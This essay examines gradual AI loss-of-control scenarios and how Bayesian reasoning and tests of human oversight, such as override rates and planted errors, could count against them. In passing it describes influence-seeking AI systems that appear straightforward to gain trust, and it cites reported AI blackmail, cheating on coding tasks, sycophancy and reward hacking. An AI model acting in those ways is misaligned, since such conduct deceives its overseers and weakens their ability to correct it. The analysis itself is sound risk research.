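# Observations that would count against gradual AI loss-of-control scenarios

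## What gradual loss-of-control scenarios claim

In a gradual loss-of-control scenario, humans lose control over their societies through many small steps rather than one takeover. Writers on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) have more often described sudden takeovers, in which a system far more capable than any human pursues a goal its makers did not intend and seizes whatever it needs. In the gradual scenarios, companies, governments and ordinary people hand over work and decisions because machines do them faster or more cheaply. Each handover makes sense to those who make it, but after enough of them people can no longer direct their societies.

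The best-known accounts are *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). They differ a good deal, though *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) treats the last two as examples of a single class.

### Control, proxies and Goodhart drift

Much of the writing on loss of control doesn't define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition. Someone is in control if they can choose realistic goals that would not come about anyway, and can then reach them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A driver who sets out for the airport and can find another route when a road closes controls the trip.

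Defining control by what people can get done means that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, if litigants swamp a court with AI-generated fake evidence, the court may no longer reach sound verdicts. The definition also means that control always belongs to a particular person or group, at a particular level. When a delivery driver steals the truck and the parcels in it, the driver is in control rather than the company. Similarly, a person might run a household well in a country whose direction nobody can change any more.

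A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of something they care about that is harder to measure. Chin and colleagues imagine a delivery company that pays its drivers a bonus for scanning each parcel's barcode at the right address. The scan is a proxy for the parcel reaching the customer, but a driver can scan a parcel and then keep it.

Goodhart drift, after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the growing gap between a proxy and what it stands for as the proxy is pursued harder. The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded staff for the number of additional accounts that customers opened. Presumably the number once said something about how useful customers found the bank. Under pressure to raise it, staff opened fake accounts, and the count went up without the custom it was supposed to represent. (The "goal drift" that Chin and colleagues discuss is something else: two parties' aims agree at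 first and then change over time, as in a failing marriage.)

### Christiano's two failures

*What failure looks like* describes a world that fails to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. In the comments on the post, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Part I starts from the claim that some goals are easier to pursue by trial and error than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants cannot learn this way, and has to understand what they are doing. Christiano lists similar pairs: reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime; raising reported life satisfaction versus helping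 someone live a good life; increasing wealth on paper versus increasing effective control over resources. Institutions already lean towards whatever they can measure. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it should widen the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goals.

Goodhart drift then occurs across a whole society. Police forces reduce complaints and make citizens feel safer, but eventually do so by hiding their failures and suppressing the complaints. Companies increasingly profit by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Investors try to spend those profits on changing the world, but their advisers only persuade them that they have changed it.

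In Christiano's scenario, people at first notice problems and respond by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses. Eventually these fixes become too complex for human reasoning, so people leave them to trial and error as well, aimed at another measurable target. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Because looking prosperous is one of the targets, there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people really will be getting richer, and Christiano expects informed people to disagree sincerely about whether the situation is good or bad.

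Part II concerns "influence-seeking" patterns of behaviour, a term that covers corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies as well as AI systems. Training a machine learning system means searching through many possible ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. A system that tends to expand its own influence will score well, because scoring well is how it gets deployed and trusted. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such a system. One reason for worry is that a wide variety of goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes systems little by little, and might arrive at roughly the right behaviour before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Testing offers limited help, because if developers give more influence to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward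 becomes the best way to get influence.

Early on, influence-seeking systems are useful and look harmless. The danger comes once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster then sets off a cascade of failures, leaving people with influence-seeking systems that they probably cannot get rid of. In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order that is ignored, and their response runs into the same problem.

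Only the build-up in Part II is gradual, and even Part I might not take long. Christiano added in the comments that the period in which people are losing control but could still do something about it might seem "pretty brief" to an onlooker.

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today partly because people influence them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger influence, in their view, is implicit and comes from the fact that these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. The importance of this dependence is hard to see because nobody has lived in a society without it.

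Consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP in the United States, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms need workers, and people get most of the money they spend from their own work. If AI systems do the work instead, people lose their wages and the influence their spending has on what firms produce. Ideas have also needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. "Gradual Disempowerment" cites rentier states, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they live largely on oil or similar revenue.

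In these scenarios, competition drives the gradual loss of human control. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that does not, and the same is true of states. Humans can lose control this way even if every AI system follows its instructions exactly.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that attempts to use the state to protect people from the economy, or culture to protect them from the state, tend to shift the burden. If AI takes the jobs and the government pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they lose the economic leverage they had when the government depended on their taxes, and the government gains leverage over them because they depend on its payments.

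The early years would not necessarily look bad. In a simplified model in the paper, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh instead emphasizes fragility. In the paper's "accumulative hypothesis," AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but significant in total.

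A thought experiment set in 2040 illustrates this. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the top 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth. Deepfakes and targeted propaganda have made rational public discussion nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and hackers use household devices as weapons. None of these harms looks like a threat to civilisation on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots spread. Governments preoccupied with their own emergencies cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

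### Five claims

The accounts come down to five claims, though not every author makes all of them.

1. Proxies part from real goals. As AI systems push measurable targets harder, the targets separate from what they stand for, and at some point people can no longer repair them. This is the centre of Christiano's Part I. Kulveit and colleagues hold something milder, that where a market or a state already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue the reward more effectively. On either reading, measures under heavy AI optimisation should not go on tracking what people want indefinitely.

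2. Human decision-making becomes nominal. People keep their offices, votes and signatures while outcomes stop depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues picture politicians who formally decide, but who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law even is. If that is where things are heading, people who overrule the machines and change the result should become rare.

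3. Deployments become too costly to undo. Interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared delegation to AI with taking on 100 billion employees: people have no other workforce to turn to, and the new one could stop them from reversing course. Kulveit and colleagues supply a mechanism that starts earlier. People who expect machines to take over a task stop investing in the skills for it, so the human alternative decays in advance. A society in this position could not keep withdrawing important systems and going back to other ways of doing the work.

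4. Collective resistance fails under competition. Groups may win limits on AI, but whoever ignores the limits gains an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect most such limits to be stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Kasirzadeh has coordination fail for another reason, namely that every government is busy with its own crisis. Costly limits that held for decades, across rival firms and states, would be hard to square with this claim.

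5. The losses become permanent. A truck driver who skids may recover and arrive late, or may die in the crash; Chin and colleagues use the example to separate losses of control that people can make good from those they cannot. All three accounts end with the second kind. A society that lost much of its say and later won it back would have been through something else.

The five claims are about the eventual outcome, so all of them are compatible with good years along the way. In Christiano's scenario, people fix proxies successfully for a time, and Kasirzadeh depicts the path to collapse as a zigzag with local recoveries.

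### Worse lives, or less say

Readers have disagreed about what makes the same scenario bad. Later in 2019, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether Part I was likely enough to worry about, partly because its author saw no sign of it yet. One commenter replied by describing a version of Part I in which everyone alive leads a great life, with love, honour and justice, but has little control over the future. Moment to moment, that world would be better than the present one. The loss would be in what humanity could no longer choose to do, which the commenter put at more than 99% of the future's potential value, counting all the lives that might be lived. The commenter had once described this picture to about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them shared it. They found the story convincing as one in which daily life gets worse.

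The scenario has two versions. In the welfare-loss version, people's lives get worse while the measured targets improve. In the influence-loss version, people may live well but lose influence over the future. Christiano's essay describes both coerced citizens and growing wealth, so it could fit either version. However, another commenter in the exchange quoted Christiano as saying that AI would probably increase humans' absolute wealth, and that the problem was their shrinking share of influence.

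Kulveit and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between relative and absolute disempowerment. They compare relative disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who produce more elaborate art and share it more widely than before, yet remain marginal within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable in an economy that looks rich. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario fits neither version neatly. People's lives get worse, but so do the ordinary measures, and any labour survey would show the loss of nearly 40% of jobs.

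The two versions also depend on different claims. Welfare loss requires proxies to diverge from people's real goals, since otherwise the decline would show up in the proxies and people could respond to it. Influence loss does not require this, because even if every proxy tracked what people want, people could still be well supplied, content and unable to change anything that mattered.

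## When an observation counts against a scenario

An observation counts against a scenario only if it is less likely when the scenario is true than when it is false. A lot of good news fails this test. For example, in *What failure looks like*, people spot bad proxies and repair them "for a while", so someone who believes the essay should expect to see repaired proxies in the early years, just as someone who thinks it is wrong should.

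The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation counts for or against a scenario. It is the probability of the observation if the scenario is true, divided by its probability if the scenario is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more the observation counts against the scenario. The usual illustration, which also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* entry, is a medical test. The probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease depends on how often sick people test positive, how often healthy people test negative, and how common the disease is.

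Bayes' rule combines these quantities. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds here are the probability that the scenario is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% probability means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

The denominator of the ratio needs care because "the scenario is false" includes very different futures. AI progress might stall, people might stay in charge of very capable systems, or one system might seize power suddenly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* entry describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. An observation that undermines gradual loss of control supports all of these rivals to some degree, including a sudden takeover.

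### A cheap withdrawal and a costly one

Suppose someone gives a gradual loss-of-control scenario a 20% chance. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a city agency bought a chatbot last year, hardly uses it, and finds that it gives bad answers. The agency drops it, and staff go back to answering the phone. Such events should be common whether or not the scenario is true, since even a society slowly losing control would have many systems that nobody relies on. Say the probability of such an event is 0.8 if the scenario is true and 0.95 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.84, the odds of the scenario go from 0.25 to 0.21, and its probability falls from 20% to about 17%.

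Now suppose the faulty system assigns hospital beds across a whole country, and hospitals depend on it. The government withdraws it anyway, pays to retrain staff, and accepts months of delays. This should be rare if the scenario is true, because the third of the five claims is that deployments become too expensive or disruptive to undo. Suppose the probability of such a withdrawal is 0.1 if the scenario is true and 0.5 if it is false. The ratio is 0.2, so the odds of the scenario fall from 0.25 to 0.05, and its probability drops from 20% to about 5%.

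| Case | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes, if the withdrawal happens | 20% becomes, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap withdrawal | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 17% | 50% |
| Costly withdrawal | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5% | 31% |

The last column covers cases where a plainly faulty system stays in use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, explains the rule behind it in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. The probability someone starts with is a weighted average of the probabilities they could end up with, so if seeing something would move them one way, not seeing it must move them the other way. If an agency could not get rid of a chatbot it hardly used, that would be alarming and would raise the probability of the scenario from 20% to 50%. Because nearly everyone expects the agency to succeed, its success lowers the probability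 only slightly.

The results depend heavily on the inputs. Someone who thinks expensive reversals are fairly common in the early decades of a gradual loss of control might give the hospital case a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.1. The ratio is then 0.8, and the costly withdrawal also lowers the scenario's probability only from 20% to about 17%. Two people can agree on every fact about the withdrawal and still disagree about what it shows, because they expect the scenario's early years to look different. It helps if they state those expectations before the withdrawal happens.

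### Sixty withdrawals

Lists of cancelled government systems contain dozens of entries, and multiplying the likelihood ratios for all of them can produce unwarranted confidence. For example, if sixty agencies each dropped software they could easily do without, and each withdrawal had a ratio of 0.84, multiplying would reduce a 20% probability to about 1 in 120,000.

The multiplication is valid only if the cases are independent, both on the assumption that the scenario is true and on the assumption that it is false. Otherwise, the probabilities for each case have to take the earlier cases into account. Suppose all sixty withdrawals have the same explanation: the clerks who used to do the work are still employed and remember how. Suppose also that this condition has a probability of 0.8 if the scenario is true and 0.95 if it is false, and that agencies drop their faulty systems wherever it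 holds. Then the sixty cases together have the same likelihood ratio as one case, and the scenario's probability is 17% after both the first withdrawal and the sixtieth.

Real collections will fall somewhere between these extremes. A single court ruling may force many agencies to drop the same kind of system, a newspaper investigation may lead to several cancellations, or a vendor may go out of business, ending all its contracts. There is also a selection problem, because a list of withdrawals leaves out the faulty systems that stayed in use. Sixty cancellations would mean something very different if there were 65 faulty systems than if there were 6,000, and the total can't be determined from the list alone.

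After sixty cases that fit a pattern, another case is most informative if it breaks the pattern. For example, a company with aggressive competitors might give up a profitable system, or an agency might restore a service years after the people who ran it had left.

### The absence-of-evidence objection

So far the observations have been events. The best-known objection to Christiano's Part I relies on something that had not happened. It comes from *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, whose author posted under the name Grue_Slinky and raised three objections without claiming that any of them was decisive. The one about evidence is only a few sentences long. Its steps are roughly these:

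1. Part I is gradual, so signs of it should appear well before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can do.
2. By the end of the 2010s, people had already put a lot of machine learning to use.
3. There was no particular sign of Part I.
4. So one should at least ask how capable AI systems have to be before the signs become noticeable.

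Grue_Slinky asked for a date, or at least a level of capability, and did not say that the missing signs refuted Part I. Those missing signs may be strong or very weak evidence against it, depending on how likely the scenario was to produce them. Yudkowsky makes this point about missing evidence in general in an essay on Read the Sequences. For example, gaps in the fossil record are weak evidence against an extinct species because few animals leave fossils.

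The replies on the forum attack different steps, and each one changes what people should look for.

One commenter answered that AI still had a very minor economic impact. This is a reply to the second step, because although a lot of machine learning was in use, it was not yet doing much of society's work. If so, the absence of signs in 2019 was close to what a believer in the scenario would expect, and the likelihood ratio was near 1. The reply gets weaker as AI takes on more of the economy, so someone who used it in 2019 should treat a continued absence of signs as stronger evidence against the scenario later on.

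The same commenter thought that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, and imagined a figure above 90%. This protects the scenario from counterevidence much better, because nothing observed at 10% or 40% would count for or against it. But the first real test would come after people had handed nearly everything over to AI, when it might be too late to act on the result. The threshold also fits poorly with a process that is supposed to be gradual. If proxies diverge over time from the goals they stand for, someone who expects the worst at 90% ought to have some expectation about what happens at 50%.

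The commenter did offer one early sign, the concern about unfair classifiers. A classifier is a system that sorts people or things into categories, such as loan applicants who will or won't repay. Developers can measure its accuracy but, in the commenter's view, cannot measure its fairness, so they get accuracy. In this reply, the commenter disputes the third step by saying that the evidence was there all along. But people would have built unfair classifiers whether or not society was heading for a gradual loss of control, just as they have long written unfair rules, so the ratio is again near 1. If unfair classifiers do count in the scenario's favour, then classifiers becoming fairer while companies rely on them more must count against it. People can check this now, without waiting for AI to run 90% of the economy.

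Another commenter pointed to social media, quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argued that an algorithm that tries to maximize clicks can do so by changing its users. People with extreme views are more predictable, so the algorithm does better if it makes people more extreme. Russell also said that these algorithms had destroyed the EU, NATO and democracy, which is an exaggeration, but the mechanism he described can be tested. If he is right about it, users should become more predictable the longer they use a feed, and clicks should rise while some held-out measure of what users want stays flat or falls. Researchers with access to the data could have tested both predictions in 2019. The quotation came with a note that, according to Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, the company had changed this some time before. If it did, people noticed a bad proxy and fixed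 it, which Christiano's scenario allows for.

A proponent can reasonably claim both that the catastrophe needs AI to run most of the economy and that small-scale versions of the same problem are already visible. But they shouldn't cite social media as evidence when feeds look harmful and appeal to the 90% threshold when feeds look fine, because then they will never see anything that counts against the scenario.

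Another of Grue_Slinky's objections was that people usually find the limits of a new tool without much harm. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way of solving a large class of optimization problems, and he later used it to plan a diet. The computer's first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up on the computer's diets and ate sensibly.

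A commenter replied that Dantzig's program only made recommendations, which anyone could ignore. The systems in Part I act with some autonomy, and their mistakes are subtler than recommending a tank of vinegar. If that is right, catching absurd advice is weak evidence that people will stay in control. The evidence would be much stronger if people kept catching subtle mistakes that systems had already acted on.

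The remaining objection was to singling out the difference between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals. Deep learning was also weak where data was scarce and where a task required understanding causes, and one could presumably write a worrying story about each of those weaknesses. The reply was that deep learning would probably overcome the other limitations in time, and that doing what people mean, rather than what they measure, was the ability most likely to lag. This gives the first of the five claims a fairly sharp test. If AI systems improve at hard-to-measure work about as fast as at easy-to-measure work, the gap Part I depends on is not widening.

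The exchange probably should not have changed anyone's probability by much, but it did bring out several assumptions that people could then examine separately. In a paper on geology, *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer argues that scientists who study the distant past often appeal to missing evidence even when they had little hope of finding any. These appeals make little sense on the standard probabilistic view, but Brewer defends them because they help scientists investigate auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions that connect a theory to what people should find. In the argument over Part I, the auxiliary hypotheses concern AI's share of the economy, how much systems do without approval, and which goals people can measure.

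### The demand for testable predictions

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a harsher version of the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), a reply to critics who say that the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. Their main target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from human ones, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. This argument is about sudden takeover, so objections to it do not automatically apply to the gradual scenarios.

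Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about earlier and weaker systems, not for a demonstration of an unfriendly superintelligence. They call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They also review six pieces of evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares give for "alien drives" in current models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery of users. They argue that humans do all of these things, so "human drives" would explain them better. Whether or not they are right, this is the proper kind of argument because it compares how well two hypotheses explain the same observations.

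Gradual scenarios do better by this standard than the book does. According to Barnett and colleagues, the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems. Their examples are sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers intended). In both cases a measured target has diverged from the real goal, which is a small-scale instance of the first of the five claims.

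However, the precedents are so old that new ones add little. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues brought up a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalize it for moving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres and collected the reward on each lap. Machine learning researchers have known about this problem for decades. The gradual scenarios also require that at some point people can no longer fix it.

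The essay cites OpenAI's record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence for optimism. OpenAI released models, watched what went wrong and patched the problems, and the models became far more controllable. Christiano expected fixes to work at first, so this record counts only mildly against Part I. It would be stronger evidence if fixes kept working on systems whose work people could no longer check themselves.

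Barnett and colleagues also point out that a system can be far from powerless and still be far from able to take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not conquer anyone. They expect AI systems to pass through this middle range too, which would give people time to notice problems and correct them. Writers on gradual loss of control also expect a middle period, but they think people will become more dependent on AI during it, making each correction harder than the last. The two sides therefore disagree about whether corrections get harder as the systems get more powerful, which can be observed.

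Some readers on the forum rejected the demand for evidence. One argued that some dangerous behaviours may appear only in very capable systems, and that logical arguments about the future are legitimate even when there is nothing yet to observe. This reader added that when researchers do produce such a behaviour in a lab, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Logical arguments can justify giving a scenario a high initial probability or expecting certain observations later. But if a theory predicts nothing unusual until AI is very capable, the behaviour of today's systems cannot count for or against it.

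Others say that asking for a refutation sets the wrong standard, because theories seldom fall to a single observation and evidence can accumulate by degrees. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that if a scenario is true, there is a 10% chance each year that a clear sign will appear, given that none has appeared so far, and that if the scenario is false no such sign will ever appear. Ten years without a sign would take a 20% probability down to about 8%. No single year refutes the scenario, and the decade still counts for a good deal. (Multiplying is legitimate here because each year's 10% already takes the earlier years into account.)

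A lack of warning signs counts against a scenario only if the scenario assigns some probability to signs appearing in particular years. "Humans will eventually lose control" has no deadline, so no number of years without signs can contradict it. The claim could still be true, but it is hard to see how anyone could be very confident of it while expecting nothing in particular along the way.

Gradual loss-of-control scenarios look more like climate forecasts for 2100, which normally come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, because they describe a process as well as an outcome. Defenders of predictions that cover only the outcome say that the end of a process can be easier to foresee than the middle. For example, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say when. Christiano writes in *What failure looks like* that there may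 be no medium-sized warning shots if people deal well with small failures, so a lack of serious incidents is only weak evidence against Part II. It is easier to find evidence against his prediction that states which slow down will fall behind, because a state that severely restricted AI for many years and kept up with its rivals would be hard to explain.

### Four questions to ask of any observation

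1. Which of the five claims does it test? A judge who overrules a risk score bears on whether human decisions have become nominal, and says little about whether proxies still track what people want. An observation can also count against one version of the scenario and leave the other alone. If people's lives keep improving by measures that nobody is rewarded for raising, the welfare-loss version becomes less likely. The influence-loss version hardly does.

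2. Would the scenario have predicted it anyway? Early fixes, rising incomes and popular protests all appear in Christiano's account. The useful exercise is to write down a probability for the observation on the assumption that the scenario is true, and to do it as someone who believes the scenario would. If the answer is 0.8 or more, even a certain event on the other side gives a ratio no lower than 0.8.

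3. Was the system under real competitive pressure? A public agency with no rivals can drop a faulty system and lose very little, so its decision does not test whether people can hold out against competition. It is different when a company gives up an AI system that its competitors keep, or when an army does, and then holds to the decision for years while paying for it.

4. Was the test stated in advance? After the fact, a sceptic can describe almost any withdrawal as costly, and a believer can describe it as the kind of thing that happens early on. A fair test names the observation, the date by which it should occur and the probability that each side gives it. For surveys it also has to name the smallest decline that would matter, since an equivalence test has nothing to rule out until someone does. Grue_Slinky was asking for something like this in 2019, and the nearest thing to a threshold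 in the replies was one commenter's guess of 90% of the economy.

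## Human veto over automated decisions

The second of the five claims is that humans come to make decisions in name only. A clerk rejecting a computer's recommendation seems to be evidence against this. The strength of this evidence depends on whether clerks reject the recommendations that are wrong, and on what happens after they reject them.

A human veto is effective if people use it when a decision is wrong and using it changes the outcome. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, permission to step in and a way to alter the result. Approval is mostly a formality when reviewers lack these.

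Much of what is called human oversight falls short of an effective veto. A legal right to review lets someone ask an official to reconsider a computer's refusal of a benefit, but it does nothing for people who never ask, and the official may not reach the case until months after the money was needed. A signature may add nothing to a decision already made. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes systems that include a person to tick a box but were not designed to respect that person's judgement. Some powers go unused. If a supervisor can cancel any order but has cancelled none in six years, the system may be excellent, or the supervisor may have stopped reading the orders.

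*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to give humans control but don't. It recommends that organisations explicitly test reviewers' power instead of merely asserting that a human is in the loop. Among other things, reviewers should have a minimum amount of time for safety-critical decisions, access to the primary evidence, and a measurable way to override the system.

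Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because an agency can point to the official who was supposed to catch the mistakes. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works and then get public approval.

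If Green is right, a growing number of oversight laws is hardly evidence against gradual loss of control. The second claim is that people will keep their formal powers, so anyone who believes it should expect many laws that require a human signature.

### Why override rates are ambiguous

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of automated decisions that reviewers reverse. Suppose two systems each make 10,000 decisions a year, and reviewers never reverse a correct one.

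| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 200 (2%) | 1,800 (18%) |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 90% | 10% |
| Decisions overridden | 180 (1.8%) | 180 (1.8%) |
| Errors that go through | 20 | 1,620 |

The first system has an effective veto and the second barely has one, but their override rates are identical. Real reviewers also reverse some correct decisions, which adds another unknown:

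override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

Here the catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers stop, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct decisions they stop. Reviewers who reversed a random 1.8% of decisions would have the same override rate as the reviewers in the table, and would catch 1.8% of the errors.

Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, a statistical tool that estimates, among other things, the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview inmates about every six months and enter the results, and the program rates the risk as low, medium or high. About 100 "validators" then check the rating. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, an official of the Catalan administration says that the validators' result matches the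 algorithm's in at least 95% of cases, which implies an override rate of 5% or lower.

Whether 5% is too low depends on how often the tool is wrong. An official report from 2014 found that it had rated 77% of the inmates who reoffended as medium or high risk (its sensitivity) and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk (its specificity). An outside researcher calculated from the same data that more than four in five of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures imply that well over a third of all inmates got a medium or high rating and then did not reoffend. Validators who changed 5% of ratings could have corrected at most about an eighth of these mistaken ratings.

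A high rating is not a mistake just because the inmate stays out of trouble, and the validators may have had no way of telling which inmates would. The developers have also revised the tool since 2014. The 95% figure applies to the risk rating, not to the decision to release someone, which other professionals make and which need not follow the rating. The validators' agreement with the algorithm doesn't show whether they checked its ratings carefully.

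An audit has since found a type of mistake that could help settle the matter. Euronews (2024) reports that the Spanish firm Dribia, working with justice ministry data from 2015 to 2020, found no serious discrimination by age, gender or nationality. However, the algorithm failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. If validators had been raising these inmates' ratings, they were correcting a real error. The answer matters to inmates because, according to AlgorithmWatch, they would find it very difficult to appeal against a rating, since judges regard the prison administration, not the algorithm, as the decision-maker.

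### Planting errors

In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, David Krueger, an AI researcher and co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment," suggests a more direct test: send people who review an AI system's decisions examples they should flag, and see whether they flag them. This would show whether they are rubber-stamping the decisions, which Krueger considers a loss of power that matters. Krueger is dissatisfied with measures of how much people use AI, because someone who has AI write all their code has not necessarily lost any such power.

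Suppose a hospital mixes 50 wrong recommendations into its reviewers' ordinary work, and the reviewers stop 45 of them, a catch rate of 90%. With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96% (by Wilson's method, which works well for proportions near 0 or 100%). If they stopped 450 out of 500, it would run from about 87% to 92%.

Once the reviewers' catch rate is known, the override rate can be used to estimate how often the system is wrong. If the hospital's reviewers override 1.8% of ordinary recommendations, never reverse a correct one and catch 90% of errors, then the system is wrong about 2% of the time, or between 1.9% and 2.3% allowing for uncertainty in the catch rate. If they caught only 10% of errors, the same override rate would mean that the system was wrong 18% of the time.

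The hospital also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches all 50 planted errors but also blocks every correct decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly says that oversight should reduce the risks introduced by human intervention as well as those from the AI system.

Fifty planted errors are too few to show whether reviewers are getting worse. If reviewers caught 45 one year and 40 the next, the fall from 90% to 80% could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, the hospital would need to plant roughly 200 errors each year. It would also need to spread them over many reviewers, since testing one person would measure only that person's performance.

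A commenter on Krueger's post liked the idea of testing reviewers with planted errors but saw two gaps. Testers will mostly plant errors they expect and can easily construct, and institutions may fail to act even after a reviewer spots a problem, because they fear legal liability or respond slowly. Manheim and Homewood similarly note that firms have an incentive to hide failures or not look very hard for them.

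The second gap can be large. Suppose reviewers notice 90% of errors and report 60% of those, and managers act in time on half of the reports. Then the institution stops only 27% of errors, though its reviewers would score 90% on Krueger's test. A tester could also record whether anyone stopped the decision after each planted error, and how long it took. But the tester has to remove the error before it does harm, and managers lose little by stopping a fake order. Only real cases show what managers do when stopping a decision means admitting fault or losing a large contract.

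### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, once accidentally introduced errors into the risk scores used by its child welfare hotline. Hotline workers decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect should be investigated. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it. Because of the fault, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low, though most were only slightly off.

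De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did. They analysed 11,802 referrals, excluding those where the law required an investigation or one was already open.

The workers took the tool into account but did not always follow it. Among cases whose correctly calculated risk fell in the mandatory range, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. They investigated 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake, so they rejected 43% of the mistaken labels, even though each rejection required a supervisor's approval.

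Workers did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, so the workers' suspicions seem to have been well founded. Scores that were too high showed no clear pattern except at the top of the scale.

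Workers dropped about a third of all mandatory cases, so the 43% means they rejected mistaken labels only somewhat more often than labels in general. Investigating a case with a mistaken label is also not necessarily a mistake, because De-Arteaga and colleagues define an error as a departure from what the tool should have calculated, and the tool could be wrong about a family even when working properly.

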